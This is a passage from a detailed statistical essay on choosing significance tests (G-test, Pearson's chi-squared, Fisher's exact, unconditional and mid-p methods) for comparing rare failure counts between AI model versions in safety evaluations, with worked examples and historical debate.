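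Neither statistic always had more power. With equal expected counts, X² was clearly more powerful when a few cells had most of the observations and many had almost none, while G was more powerful when a few cells were nearly empty and the rest were alike. For a team following a long series of checkpoints, that would favour X² if one checkpoint suddenly gets much worse, and G if one gets much safer.

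### Cochran's rule

The advice to worry about expected counts below 5 comes largely from a working rule that William Cochran set out in papers of 1952 and 1954. Kroonenberg and Verbeek (2018), in *The Tale of Cochran's Rule*, note that many people quote a simplified version. The original was more lenient than "every expected count must be at least 5", because it let up to one cell in five fall below 5, as long as none fell below 1. Cochran never explained where the rule came from, but he did say how accurate the chi-squared approximation should be. When it gives a p-value of 0.05, the exact p-value should lie between 0.04 and 0.06, and when it gives 0.01, the exact p-value should lie between 0.007 and 0.015.

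Kroonenberg and Verbeek checked Cochran's rule against exact calculations for 1.3 million tables, with row and column totals held fixed. It held up well for a rule from before the age of computers. Tables with two rows and four or five columns stayed within Cochran's limits. Tables with two rows and three columns needed a wider band, from 0.03 to 0.07, and only 73 of about a million fell outside it.

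But Cochran gave separate advice for two-by-two tables, which are what a comparison of two versions produces, so the rule doesn't apply to them. He recommended Fisher's exact test for fewer than 20 observations, and for 20 to 40 if any expected count was below 5. Above 40, he recommended X² with a continuity correction, which reduces each gap between observed and expected counts by 0.5 before squaring it. The running example has 2,000 observations, so his advice would be to use the corrected X². Its value is 3.21, with a p-value of 0.073, slightly above the 0.062 from Fisher's test.

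Without the correction, two-by-two tables need much larger counts than the popular rule suggests. Kroonenberg and Verbeek found that the smallest expected count had to be about 15 to stay within even the wider band. For two versions with the same number of runs, that means about 30 failures in total. The error also doesn't shrink steadily as counts grow. In two groups of 16, a nominal 5% test had a true false-positive rate of 2.9% with 13 events in total, 7.3% with 14 and 3.2% with 15. Kroonenberg and Verbeek recommend an exact test for any two-by-two table with fixed totals, since a computer can run it almost instantly.

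A defender of Pearson's test can fairly object to the standard it is judged by, because an evaluation fixes the number of runs but not the number of failures. Kroonenberg and Verbeek themselves think exact tests are rarely necessary when only one set of totals is fixed. In the running example, Pearson's p-value of 0.025 looks much too small compared with 0.062 but slightly too large compared with 0.020.

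In 1947 Egon Pearson, Karl's son, proposed a small adjustment for two-by-two tables, multiplying X² by (N − 1)/N, where N is the total number of observations. With the totals fixed, the mean of X² is N/(N − 1), and the adjustment brings it back to 1. In the running example, the unadjusted mean is 2,000/1,999, or about 1.0005. Kroonenberg and Verbeek cite a 2007 paper in which Ian Campbell found the adjusted statistic more accurate when only one set of totals is fixed.

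Multiplying X² by (N − 1)/N makes no practical difference in most safety evaluations, because N is large even when failures are few. With 2,000 runs, X² is 5.01 with or without this factor. With only 23 runs per model and a result of 0 failures against 5, the factor raises the p-value only from 0.018 to 0.019.

### Can a correction rescue G?

If G is too large on average, the obvious remedy is to divide it by something. D. A. Williams worked out a suitable divisor in 1976. With r rows and c columns, it is:

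q = 1 + (Σ 1/rᵢ − 1)(Σ 1/cⱼ − 1) / [6N(r − 1)(c − 1)]

Here rᵢ is the share of all observations in row i, and cⱼ is the share in column j. In the running example, each version has half of the runs, so the first sum is 4. The shares of failures and non-failures are 0.0025 and 0.9975, so the second sum is about 401. Therefore q = 1 + (3 × 400)/12,000 = 1.10. For rare failures and equal runs, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/(2F), where F is the total number of failures.

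Sharp (2008), in *Tests for Independence in Two-Way Contingency Tables with Small Samples*, tested the correction on sparse tables with five columns, simulating 10,000 tables per condition. In the tables with two rows, one cell in each row had an expected count of 1. With the null hypothesis true, a nominal 5% test rejected at these rates:

| Expected count in the other cells | X² | Plain G | G with Williams's correction |
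|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1% | 10.4% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 4.2% | 7.5% | 5.4% |

This answers Koehler and Larntz. The corrected G-test's false-positive rate is closer to 5% than that of Pearson's test, which Sharp describes as safe but conservative. The correction can also change whether the difference between two versions is significant. With three failures against none, it raises the G-test's p-value from 0.041 to 0.059, so the G-test, like Pearson's test, needs four failures to reach significance.

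A simpler divisor, which treats all rows as equally common and all columns as equally common, is a poor shortcut for safety evaluations because it in effect assumes that half of all runs fail. In the running example it equals 1.0008, so dividing by it barely changes the statistic. Sharp did find that it worked fairly well in his tables.

Sharp also cites Morten Frydenberg and Jens Jensen, who argued in 1989 that such corrections assume a statistic that varies continuously, and who found serious errors in tables with just three or four cells. Sharp thinks this is too pessimistic for two-way tables, but his smallest table had ten cells. The continuity assumption fits rare failures poorly, because five failures divided between two versions give G only three possible values.

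When the counts are 0 and 5, Williams's correction lowers G from 6.94 to 6.31 and raises its p-value from 0.008 to about 0.012. Sharp's more elaborate version of the formula divides G by 1.15, which gives a p-value of 0.014. Dividing by 1.16, G's actual average when the total is five, still gives only about 0.014, because G has just three possible values at that total and rescaling moves them without adding any in between. The divisor would have to be about 2 to reach Fisher's p-value of 0.062.

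## The case for Fisher's exact test

Fisher's exact test needs no divisor, because it gets its p-value by adding up exact probabilities, not from the chi-squared curve. *Yates and Contingency Tables* (Hitchcock, 2009) traces the test to the early 1930s, when Ronald Fisher suggested it to his former assistant Frank Yates, who published it in 1934. Joseph Irwin had finished a paper on the same test in May 1933, but it wasn't published until 1935.

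### Dealing out the failures

Yates (1934), in *Contingency Tables Involving Small Numbers and the χ2 Test*, starts from two samples with the same unknown rate, p. Suppose the versions have n₁ and n₂ runs, with k₁ and k₂ failures. Write N for all the runs, F for all the failures, and C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The probability of the table is then:

C(n₁, k₁) × C(n₂, k₂) × p^F × (1 − p)^(N − F)

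The probability of F failures in all N runs, however they divide, is C(N, F) × p^F × (1 − p)^(N − F). Dividing the first expression by the second gives the probability of this particular division once the total is known:

C(n₁, k₁) × C(n₂, k₂) / C(N, F)

This is the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes cards dealt from a pack without replacement. The unknown failure rate cancels out, so Fisher's test doesn't require an estimate of it. The other two tests do, and in the running example that estimate is based on just five failures.

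For the running example, the probability that all five failures belong to the new version is:

(1,000/2,000) × (999/1,999) × (998/1,998) × (997/1,997) × (996/1,996) = 0.0311

If two versions are run equally often and have the same failure rate, the first failure has a one-half chance of belonging to the new version. The chance that each later failure also belongs to it is almost exactly one half. All five failures coming from the old version is as probable as all five coming from the new one, so the two-sided p-value for either result is 0.062. This is close to the probability that five coin flips all land the same way, which is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625.

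When failures are rare and both versions have the same number of runs, the p-value for 0 failures against K is about 2 × (1/2)ᴷ. With unequal runs, the probabilities change. If the new version had only 1,000 of the 11,000 runs and both versions failed at the same rate, each failure would have a one in 11 chance of occurring in the new version. Three failures in the new version and none in the old would then give a p-value below 0.001.

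### From three failures to six

Direct calculation for 1,000 runs per version gives this ladder:

| Failures, old against new | G-test | Pearson's test | Fisher's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 against 3 | 0.041 | 0.083 | 0.250 |
| 0 against 4 | 0.018 | 0.045 | 0.125 |
| 0 against 5 | 0.008 | 0.025 | 0.062 |
| 0 against 6 | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.031 |

The tests reach the 5% level at three, four and six failures respectively, and the 1% level at five, seven and eight.

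The top row is the biggest problem for the G-test. All three failures fall on one version, which would happen one time in four if the versions were identical, yet the result is significant under the G-test. The G-test's p-value is still too small when the total number of failures is allowed to vary. If both versions fail at 0.15%, the pooled rate in that row, the probability of a G this large is about 0.086, twice the G-test's p-value.

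The misleading p-value of 0.008 comes from referring G to the chi-squared curve, not from the likelihood ratio. In the running example that ratio is about 32, and Fisher's one-sided p-value is 1/32. They match this way for any result of 0 against K with equal runs, because both calculations reduce to 2^K.

*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), a recent safety paper, uses the test in this way. It compares three models on ten prompts, most of them run 240 times per model, with a chi-squared test by default and Fisher's test where an expected count is below 5. On a prompt about a former client's credentials, the response being counted appeared in none of one model's runs and two of another's (0.0% and 0.8%). The reported p-value is 0.499, which is the chance that two such responses, assigned at random to the two models' runs, would both fall to the same model. The G-test would have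 given 0.095.

### Why hold the total fixed?

An evaluation fixes the number of runs but not the number of failures, so holding the total at five in the calculation needs a justification. Yates gave one by treating all 2,000 runs as a single sample, in which five failed, and adding the version labels afterwards. If the versions behave alike, we can't tell from a run which version produced it, so the labels "old" and "new" might as well have been assigned at random. The total number of failures is the same however the labels are assigned.

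Yates also showed that the fixed total does no harm to the false-alarm rate. If no more than 5% of the probability counts as significant for each possible total, no more than 5% can count as significant overall, whatever the true failure rate. Neither of the other tests offers that guarantee. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, credit confidence intervals derived from Fisher's test with the same property: they contain the true odds ratio at least as often as promised, for any amount of data. (They still prefer Bayesian intervals, because Fisher's are wider than necessary.)

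Fifty years later, Yates (1984), in *Tests of Significance for 2 × 2 Contingency Tables*, defended the fixed total with a bet. A gambler deals five cards face down from each of two shuffled packs and bets that the first pack has supplied at least three more red cards than the second. The chance of winning is about 0.055. Someone then mixes the ten cards together and turns them face up. The chance is now 0.103 if five are red, 0.024 if six are red, and zero if nine are red. Having seen the ten cards, the gambler would be foolish to keep using 0.055.

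The running example works the same way. Suppose both versions really fail at 0.25%. Direct calculation then gives:

| Total failures | How often this total occurs | Chance that X² is 5.01 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | 44% | 0 |
| 5 | 18% | 0.062 |
| 6 | 15% | 0.031 |
| 7 | 10% | 0.015 |
| 8 or more | 13% | 0.019 on average |

The average over all the rows is 0.020, which is why Pearson's 0.025 looked slightly conservative. The average is that low largely because 44% of evaluations would produce too few failures to reach an X² of 5.01, however those failures were divided. A team that has observed five failures knows that its evaluation isn't one of those. *A Survey of Exact Inference for Contingency Tables* (Agresti, 1992) quotes Fisher's reply to a proposal to let the total vary: "these less informative possibilities should not affect our judgment of significance".

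I find no good answer to this argument for a team interpreting one result. It is less compelling for a team choosing a test to use on hundreds of comparisons, where critics say Fisher's test is too cautious. According to Hitchcock, one of these critics, Graham Upton, recommended against the test for two independent samples in 1982 but changed his mind in 1992, deciding that it was unfair to judge a test with so few possible outcomes by whether its false-alarm rate matches a nominal level.

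### Many runs, few failures

The torn-ligament example, in which only the exact test gave a P value above 0.05 for a 9 to 2 split, comes from John McDonald's handbook of biological statistics. Based on such cases, McDonald (2014), in *Small numbers in chi-square and G–tests*, recommends always using an exact test when there are fewer than 1,000 observations. He considers the old threshold of five expected counts per cell outdated because it dates from when exact tests were tedious to calculate.

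Taken literally, the rule wouldn't cover the running example, which has 2,000 runs. But McDonald adds that an exact test is still worth trying on a larger sample if any expected count is quite small. For rare failures, this exception matters more than the rule. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 runs per model typically produce no failures. Fay (2026), in *exactci*, also recommends an exact test for comparing 2 events in 17,877 with 10 in 20,000, because the counts are low despite the large samples.

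Even when both versions have the same number of runs, the chi-squared approximation improves only slowly as the number of failures grows. If 100 rare failures split 60 to 40 between them, the exact p-value is 0.057, while Pearson's test gives 0.046 and the G-test gives 0.045.

McDonald's limit of 1,000 is partly based on computing time, which isn't a concern when failures are rare. Pedersen (1996) points out in *Fishing for Exactness* that the number of possible tables depends on the smallest row or column total. If two versions have a million runs each and five failures in total, there are only six possible tables.

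One of Pedersen's results also favours the G-test. In a sample of 1.4 million word pairs from the *Wall Street Journal*, "utility industry" occurred once, against an expected 0.08 occurrences. Fisher's test gave a p-value of 0.072, the G-test 0.068 and Pearson's chi-squared test 0.0007. The word totals in that table are extremely uneven, as run totals are when a team compares a short test of a new checkpoint with a long record.

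The G-test is often inaccurate when the groups are equal in size. *Fisher's exact test of independence*, another page of McDonald's handbook, describes a study of 150 king penguins, 50 in each of three nesting areas, of which 7, 6 and 1 died within a year. The researchers used a G-test and reported a significant difference (p = 0.048). Fisher's test gives p = 0.090, and Pearson's chi-squared test, by direct calculation, gives p = 0.087. So each approximation works well on some tables and badly on others, and an analyst who uses the exact test doesn't have to know which kind of table they have.

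Moore compared G with the exact test on a much larger dataset, 19,460,068 pairs of English and French words from translated Canadian parliamentary debates. Of these pairs, 62% occurred together only once. He calculated the exact one-sided p-value for every pair, then used regression, rather than the chi-squared curve, to predict these p-values from the log-likelihood ratio, which is half of G. The fit looked nearly perfect, with an r² of 0.99999, but a typical error still changed a p-value by a factor of up to 1.7.

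Those errors mattered when Moore estimated how many of the highest-scoring pairs were there by chance. Even after he refitted the formula to the scores of most interest, it underestimated that number at almost every cut-off. The largest underestimate, by a factor of about eight, was just below the score of pairs whose words each occur only once, where expected counts are smallest. The exact calculation took 66.7 minutes, 16% longer than the 57.4 minutes for the approximation, and Moore saw no reason to accept the approximation to save that much time. On the running example, his original formula gives a one-sided p-value of 0.010, while the exact value is 0.031.

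### Yates's correction

Exact tests took a long time to calculate in 1934, so Yates proposed a quicker approximation. His continuity correction, which Cochran later recommended, reduces each difference between an observed and expected count by 0.5. The correction is needed because a continuous curve is being used to approximate whole-number counts. A count of 8 is represented by the interval from 7.5 to 8.5, so the area for "8 or more" should start at 7.5. For eight or more heads in ten coin tosses, the exact probability is 0.0547. The curve gives 0.0290 without the correction and 0.0569 with it.

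Yates applied the exact test to data on infants' teeth, from which a 1914 paper had concluded that bottle-feeding causes misalignment. Of 20 breast-fed children, 4 had normal teeth, compared with 4 of 72 children who had been bottle-fed at least some of the time. Pearson's test gave a one-sided p-value of 0.021, just significant at the two-sided 5% level. The exact test gave 0.065 and the chi-squared test with Yates's continuity correction gave 0.057. Neither is significant at that level, so the data didn't establish the paper's conclusion.

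For three, four, five and six failures against none, the corrected p-values are 0.248, 0.133, 0.073 and 0.041. At the 5% level, they lead to the same decisions as Fisher's test. At the 1% level, the corrected test is stricter and requires nine failures against none, while Fisher's test requires eight.

Yates's continuity correction is much less dependable when the versions have unequal numbers of runs. Yates reckoned that an expected count of 3 per version is enough for reasonable accuracy when the possible divisions of the failures are symmetrical, as they are with equal runs, but that a version with only a tiny share of the runs needs an expected count of about 40. Conover, in *Some Reasons for Not Using the Yates Continuity Correction*, similarly found that with fixed totals the correction reliably helps only if the two row totals or the two column totals are equal.

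Hitchcock concludes that computers have made the continuity correction unnecessary, since the exact test runs instantly on small tables and the correction barely matters on large ones. But McDonald warns that some programs still apply it automatically. Two teams could therefore run a chi-squared test on the same counts, 0 against 5 failures, and report p-values of 0.025 without the correction and 0.073 with it.

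### Which results are as extreme?

A two-sided p-value also counts results in the opposite direction that are at least as extreme as the observed one, but statisticians disagree about which results those are. The widely used statistics program R sums the probabilities of all tables that are no more probable than the observed one, according to *Fisher's Exact Test for Count Data* in R Documentation. Yates preferred to double the one-sided p-value. Another option is to sum the probabilities of all tables whose X² is at least as large as the observed table's.

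When the two groups are the same size, all three rules agree because the possible divisions are symmetrical, but even the slightest imbalance can make them disagree. Agresti gives the example of 10 events in 100 against 20 in 100, for which every rule gives a p-value of 0.073. Adding one observation to the first group, making it 10 in 101, changes the p-value to 0.069 under doubling and 0.050 under the other two rules. For Fay's example of 2 events in 17,877 against 10 in 20,000, R's rule gives 0.042, while direct calculation by doubling gives 0.061.

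R's Fisher test can even report a p-value and a confidence interval that disagree. Fay (2026), in *exact2x2*, compares 6 events in 18 with 12 in 17. The p-value is 0.044, which indicates a difference, but the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 0.04 to 1.06, which includes 1 and so does not. The interval is based on the doubling rule, which gives a p-value of 0.061. A team can avoid this problem by giving both versions the same number of runs. Otherwise, it should choose a rule before seeing the failures.

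Choosing which tables count as more extreme is harder with more than two groups, because a table can depart from expectation in many directions. For the study of drinking in pregnancy, with its five levels of drinking, Agresti reports an exact p-value of 0.034 using X² to rank the tables and 0.139 using G.

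## The case for less cautious exact methods

Fisher's exact test keeps false alarms below 5%, but usually so far below that critics call it wasteful. They object that the test fixes the total number of failures, which leaves so few possible tables that five failures can't give a significant result at the 5% level, however they are split between the versions. Eight failures can, but only if all eight fall on one version, which would happen 0.8% of the time if the versions were identical.

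Averaged over all the totals that might occur, Fisher's test gives far fewer false alarms than its nominal level allows. If both versions fail at 0.25%, a nominal 5% test has a false-alarm rate of about 0.9%, by direct calculation. The gap closes slowly as counts grow. Yates reproduces figures from Joseph Berkson, who attacked the test in 1978. When both groups had a true rate of 20%, the one-sided 5% test gave false alarms 1.5% of the time with 10 observations per group and 3.5% with 100. A test this strict also misses real regressions that a less strict one would detect.

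In theory, a test could use up the rest of the 5% by deciding borderline results at random. With five failures in total, the analyst would draw a random number and call a 5–0 split significant about four times in five. Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, show why nobody does this. For 1 event in 6 against 7 in 9, two researchers applying the randomised test to the same data would reach opposite conclusions 42% of the time. Critics of Fisher's test have looked for other ways to recover the lost power.

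### Letting the total vary

George Barnard proposed an alternative in 1945. It fixes only the number of runs per version, so statisticians call it an unconditional test. The calculation has four steps:

1. List every table the evaluation could produce. With 1,000 runs per version, each can have between 0 and 1,000 failures, which makes about a million tables.
2. Rank the tables by how strongly they suggest different failure rates.
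3. Assume some shared failure rate, and add up the probabilities of all tables that rank at least as high as the observed one.
4. Repeat the third step for every shared rate from 0 to 1. The largest sum is the p-value.

In the notation used earlier, with i and j for the two failure counts and T for the ranking statistic:

p-value = max over p of Σ C(n₁, i) × C(n₂, j) × p^(i + j) × (1 − p)^(N − i − j)

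The sum runs over the tables for which T is at least as large as its observed value. We take the maximum over all possible rates because we don't know the true one. The sum at the true rate can't exceed this maximum, so a 5% test is guaranteed to give false alarms at most 5% of the time, which makes the test exact.

Agresti's 1992 survey compares three successes in three trials with none in three. Fisher's two-sided p-value is 0.100. If the total number of successes can vary, the probability of a result this extreme is 2p³(1 − p)³, where p is the success probability in both groups. This peaks at 1/32, or 0.031, when p = 1/2.

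For the running example, with 0 failures against 5, ranking the tables by X² gives these sums by direct calculation:

| Shared failure rate | Failures expected in all | Probability of an X² of 5.01 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 0.003 |
| 0.25% | 5 | 0.020 |
| 0.3% | 6 | 0.022 |
| 0.4% | 8 | 0.024 |
| 10% | 200 | 0.025 |
| 45% | 900 | 0.026 |

The p-value is the maximum, about 0.026. It is less than half of Fisher's 0.062 and very close to the 0.025 that Pearson's test gives using the chi-squared distribution.

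Martín Andrés, Sánchez Quevedo and colleagues (2005) explain in *On the Validity Condition of the Chi-Squared Test in 2×2 Tables* that the right continuity correction depends on which exact test the chi-squared curve is meant to approximate. For Fisher's test, it is Yates's 0.5. For Barnard's test with equal groups, it is 2/N, or 0.001 in the running example, which is so small that Pearson's test comes close to Barnard's without it. The long dispute over whether to correct Pearson's test is therefore largely about whether to hold the total number of failures fixed.

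The p-value in the last row of the table comes from a shared failure rate of 45%, which nobody who has seen 5 failures in 2,000 runs would find plausible. Roger Berger and Dennis Boos proposed a remedy in 1994, which *Exact inference for categorical data* (Agresti, 2001) describes as an answer to a main criticism of the unconditional approach. The analyst first computes a very wide confidence interval for the shared rate, such as 99.9%, and looks for the maximum only inside it. Adding the remaining 0.001 to the result preserves the guarantee. For the running example, the interval runs from about 0.03% to 0.87%, and the p-value hardly changes because the sums inside the interval are nearly as large as the one at 45%. The restriction matters more in an example from *Analysis of 2x2 contingency tables* (Lydersen, 2018), where it lowers a p-value from 0.082 to 0.0499.

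### The ranking can change the verdict

R. D. Boschloo's test, published in 1970, follows the same four steps but ranks the tables by their Fisher p-values. In effect, it measures how often Fisher's test would give a p-value as small as the observed one. *Hypothesis testing and confidence sets* (2021) presents Boschloo's test as a correction, on the view that it is a mistake to apply Fisher's test when only the group sizes are fixed.

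Boschloo's p-value can never be larger than Fisher's. At any shared failure rate, a Fisher p-value of 0.062 or less occurs at most 6.2% of the time, so the maximum over all shared rates can't exceed 0.062. In the running example, direct calculation gives a Boschloo p-value of about 0.057, only slightly below Fisher's. The maximum occurs where both versions fail on half their runs. At that rate, with 1,000 runs per version and hundreds of failures, Fisher's test is only slightly conservative, which leaves Boschloo's test little room to improve on it.

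Here the Berger–Boos restriction does make a difference. With the same 99.9% interval, it lowers Boschloo's p-value to about 0.035. Two analysts could both report "Boschloo's test" on 0 failures against 5 and disagree about significance at the 5% level, because one used software that includes failure rates outside that interval and the other used software that excludes them.

Barnard's own ranking of tables was more elaborate than ranking by X² or Fisher's p-value. It starts from the most extreme tables and adds others one at a time, always choosing the neighbouring table that keeps the worst-case probability lowest. Many accounts of Barnard's test, including Agresti's, rank by X² or its square root instead. Different rankings can give different p-values, so a report that uses Barnard's test should also state the ranking.

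Fay and Hunsberger describe another awkward property, that an extra observation can raise the p-value whether it is a success or a failure. In one unconditional test, comparing 5 successes in 9 with 7 in 7 gives a p-value of 0.0496. Adding an observation to the second group raises it to 0.051 if the observation is a success and 0.172 if it is a failure. A team can thus lose a significant result by adding a run, even when that run has the same outcome as the rest of its group.

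### Counting half of the observed probability

The mid-p value is much easier to compute. It keeps Fisher's fixed total but counts only half the probability of results as extreme as the observed one, plus all the probability of more extreme results. When five failures split 5–0, no result is more extreme, so the mid-p value is half of 0.062, or 0.031.

The mid-p value halves the probability of the observed result so that its average matches that of a p-value from a continuous distribution, which is 0.5 when the two versions are identical. Fisher's p-values average more than that because each includes the whole probability of the observed result. With the total held at five, direct calculation gives an average of 0.75 for Fisher's p-value and exactly 0.5 for the mid-p value. The mid-p value is also related to the randomised test, in which the analyst multiplies the observed result's probability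 by a random number between 0 and 1. The mid-p value replaces that random number with its average, 0.5, so two analysts always get the same answer.

This removes the guarantee that the false-alarm rate stays at or below the nominal level. Given five failures in total, a 5% mid-p test calls every 5–0 split significant, although identical versions would produce one 6.2% of the time. The rate can still exceed 5% when the total is allowed to vary. If both versions fail on half of their 1,000 runs, it is about 5.2%. An excess that small is unlikely to bother many evaluators, and Lydersen considers large violations rare. Agresti's survey cites 1991 work by Karim Hirji and colleagues, who found that the mid-p test's false-alarm rate was closer to the nominal level than those of the usual large-sample tests. Its advantage was greatest when the shared rate was near 0 or 1, or when the groups differed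 greatly in size. Rare-failure comparisons always involve rates near 0 and often involve groups of very different sizes.

Direct calculation for 1,000 runs per version puts the exact methods in this order:

| Method | p-value for 0 against 5 | Failures needed against none for p < 0.05 | Guaranteed false-alarm limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's exact test | 0.062 | 6 | yes |
| Boschloo's test, all shared rates | 0.057 | 6 | yes |
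| Mid-p value | 0.031 | 5 | no |
| Unconditional test ranked by X² | 0.026 | 4 | yes |

The unconditional test ranked by X² is the least cautious of the four tests, and its false-alarm rate is still guaranteed to stay within the chosen limit. On these tables, it gives an evaluator more power than Fisher's test without raising that limit. However, the evaluator must accept that the total number of failures may vary, which Fisher's defenders reject.

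### Does the total say anything about the difference?

By 1949 Barnard had publicly disowned his test and sided with Fisher. *What is a randomization test?* (2022) attributes the test's continued use to an impression that it is more powerful.

Yates traced the disagreement to a single factor, using an example with three trials in each group, where one group has three successes and the other has none. Suppose the shared success rate is 1/2. The probability of getting three successes in all six trials is 20/64, and once there are three, the probability that they all fall in one group is 0.100. Barnard's original test multiplies the two probabilities to get 0.031, while Fisher's uses only the second. Yates saw no reason for the factor of 20/64 to strengthen the evidence of a difference, since it concerns the total number of successes and not how they were divided between the groups.

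His position requires the total to carry almost no information about the difference. Barnard measured this in his 1984 discussion of Yates's paper. He compared equal success rates with an odds ratio of about 7.4, meaning that the odds of success are 7.4 times as high in one group as in the other. The split of the three successes between the groups favoured the difference by a factor of 8.4, while the total favoured it by a factor of only 1.17. On a logarithmic scale, the split supplied almost 14 times as much information as the total.

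The argument is even stronger for rare failures. With 1,000 runs of each version, the probability of exactly five failures in total is 0.176 if both versions fail at 0.25%, and also 0.176 if the old version never fails and the new one fails at 0.5%. A total of five therefore gives practically no reason to favour either hypothesis, and practically all the evidence about a difference lies in how the five failures divide between the versions.

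Critics can accept this and still prefer an unconditional test for a team that runs hundreds of comparisons. Over that many, a test whose false-positive rate is 0.9% when 5% is allowed will miss regressions that a less cautious test would detect.

Yates drew a partial answer from quality control. Egon Pearson had described a wartime procedure for testing batches of anti-tank shot, in which inspectors fired a sample from each batch alongside standard shot at the same plate. If nearly all the shots penetrated, or nearly none did, the trial couldn't distinguish a good batch from a bad one. Yates thought inspectors should label such results "No verdict" and test again instead of counting them as passes.

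In the running example, a 5% Fisher test cannot reach significance when an evaluation has five or fewer failures in total. If both versions fail at 0.25%, about 62% of evaluations are of this kind, and leaving them out raises the false-alarm rate from 0.9% to 2.3%. Yates's point therefore explains much of the apparent caution, but the rate is still less than half of the permitted 5%. The remaining gap arises because six, seven or eight failures can be divided between the two versions in only a few ways.

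Fisher's test has a separate justification when subjects are randomly assigned to groups. If a treatment does nothing, each patient would have had the same outcome in either group, so the total is the same however patients are assigned. *What is a randomization test?* reserves the term "randomization test" for such designs and calls Fisher's test on two independent samples a "quasi-randomization test". A comparison of model versions usually involves independent samples, since both versions run and finished runs aren't randomly assigned to one or the other. The case for fixing the total in such a comparison therefore rests on the argument about information.

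That argument has persuaded many statisticians but hasn't ended the dispute. According to Fay and Hunsberger, most of those who discussed Yates's paper agreed with him. Later reviews have given more weight to power. Kroonenberg and Verbeek prefer to fix both sets of totals, but still described the debate as ongoing in 2018. Agresti suspects that most objections come more from the conservatism caused by having so few possible tables than from philosophy, and that these objections fade as the number of possible tables grows.

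### How much power is at stake?

*Recommended tests for association in 2×2 tables* (Lydersen, Fagerland and Laake, 2009) reports that unconditional tests keep the false-positive rate within the significance level and are generally more powerful than Fisher's test in small and moderate samples. Lydersen's later slides use a trial of adrenaline for children in cardiac arrest as an example. One of 34 children survived for 24 hours after a high dose, against 7 of 34 after a standard dose. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.054, and the unconditional test that ranks tables by X² gives 0.028. The mid-p value, by direct calculation, is 0.030, which is close to the unconditional result and takes far less computing.

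Baas, Racah and colleagues (2025), in *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests*, made a broader comparison. They calculated power exactly, without simulation, for one-sided tests at the 2.5% level with 20 to 300 participants. They also built a new test by using computer optimisation to choose which tables count as significant. The chosen set has the highest average power over all pairs of success rates, provided that the false-alarm rate stays within 2.5% at every success rate the two groups could share.

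Some of their results for equal groups are below. Both unconditional tests use the Berger–Boos restriction.

| Participants per group | True rates | Fisher's test | Unconditional, ranked by mid-p | Unconditional, ranked by X² | Optimised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% and 15% | 63.7% | 76.0% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| 150 | 1% and 7% | 70.3% | 78.6% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| 150 | 30% and 46% | 78.6% | 81.6% | 81.6% | 81.8% |

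The optimised test's average advantage in power over Fisher's test shrinks from 9.8 percentage points with 20 participants to 1.1 with two groups of 150. But those averages give equal weight to every pair of rates, and most pairs are very different from those in a safety evaluation. With 150 participants per group, the advantage is about 3 points when the rates are 30% and 46%, but 10 points when they are 1% and 7%. When one version rarely fails, Fisher's test can therefore still lose power at sample sizes where the loss would be negligible for common events.

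Unequal groups make the choice of ranking more important, though no ranking had the highest power in every case. With 10 participants in one group and 40 in the other, and true rates of 1% and 35%, both unconditional tests had 73% power, compared with 81% for the optimised test and 51% for Fisher's. With 40 participants in the first group and 10 in the second, and true rates of 20% and 68%, ranking by mid-p gave 81% power and ranking by X² gave 76%.

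The optimised test took up to about two hours to construct for 300 participants, so it is impractical for evaluations with thousands of runs. For larger trials, Baas and colleagues recommend the mid-p test if a slight excess of false alarms is tolerable. Unconditional tests with the Berger–Boos restriction can still be computed for a single table with fairly large samples, and they keep the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level.

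Agresti calls the mid-p value "a sensible compromise" between exact methods that are too conservative and large-sample methods of uncertain accuracy. In one comparison, he calculated the coverage of 95% confidence intervals for the odds ratio at 10,000 randomly chosen pairs of rates, with 10 observations per group. The usual exact intervals contained the true value 99.0% of the time on average, and the mid-p intervals 97.0%. The mid-p intervals were typically about half as long, but their coverage dropped to 93.8% at the least favourable pair of rates. Agresti would still use an ordinary exact method where someone must be able to rely on the stated error limit, such as in drug approval or lawsuits. Similarly, Fay and Hunsberger suggest Fisher's test for speed, an unconditional test ranked by mid-p for more power, and the mid-p value itself when a strict guarantee isn't vital.

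## Cells with more than twice the expected count

Exact tests take very little compute on small tables, but many analysts still get their p-values from the chi-squared distribution, so they have to choose between G and X². According to a popular rule of thumb, the G-test is better whenever any cell's observed count is more than twice its expected count (O > 2E).

The rule is based on a mostly sound mathematical argument about infinite series, but that argument concerns how well X² approximates G. A team comparing model versions instead needs to know how close a p-value is to the true probability.

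### Where the factor of two comes from

Write d for the gap O − E in a cell. Then O/E is 1 + d/E, and G is 2 Σ (E + d) ln(1 + d/E). The logarithm has a standard expansion, the Mercator series:

ln(1 + x) = x − x²/2 + x³/3 − x⁴/4 + …

Putting d/E in place of x, multiplying out and collecting powers of d gives:

G = 2 Σ d + Σ d²/E − Σ d³/(3E²) + Σ d⁴/(6E³) − …

The first sum is zero, because the observed and expected counts have the same total. The second is X², so Pearson's statistic is the leading term of a series for G. Ronald Fisher had this expansion by 1922. When every gap is small relative to its expected count, the later terms hardly matter. A cell with 110 observations where 100 were expected adds 1 to X², and the next term subtracts only 0.03.

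In the running example, with 0 failures against 5, each failure cell has a gap as large as its expected count of 2.5. The cubed terms cancel because one gap is positive and the other negative. Adding the remaining terms raises the total for the two failure cells from 5.00 to 5.83, 6.17 and 6.35, and the series eventually converges to 6.93. X² is therefore well below G here, even though the series converges.

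The series that adds terms to X² does not converge to G when O is more than 2E, because d/E is then above 1 and its powers grow faster than the divisors. For a cell with 3 failures where 0.62 were expected, the first four terms are 9.2, −11.7, 22.6 and −52.1, so the running total goes from 9.2 to −2.6, then to 20.0 and −32.1. The cell's actual contribution to G, calculated on the same basis, is 4.7.

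### From a one-page note to a rule of thumb

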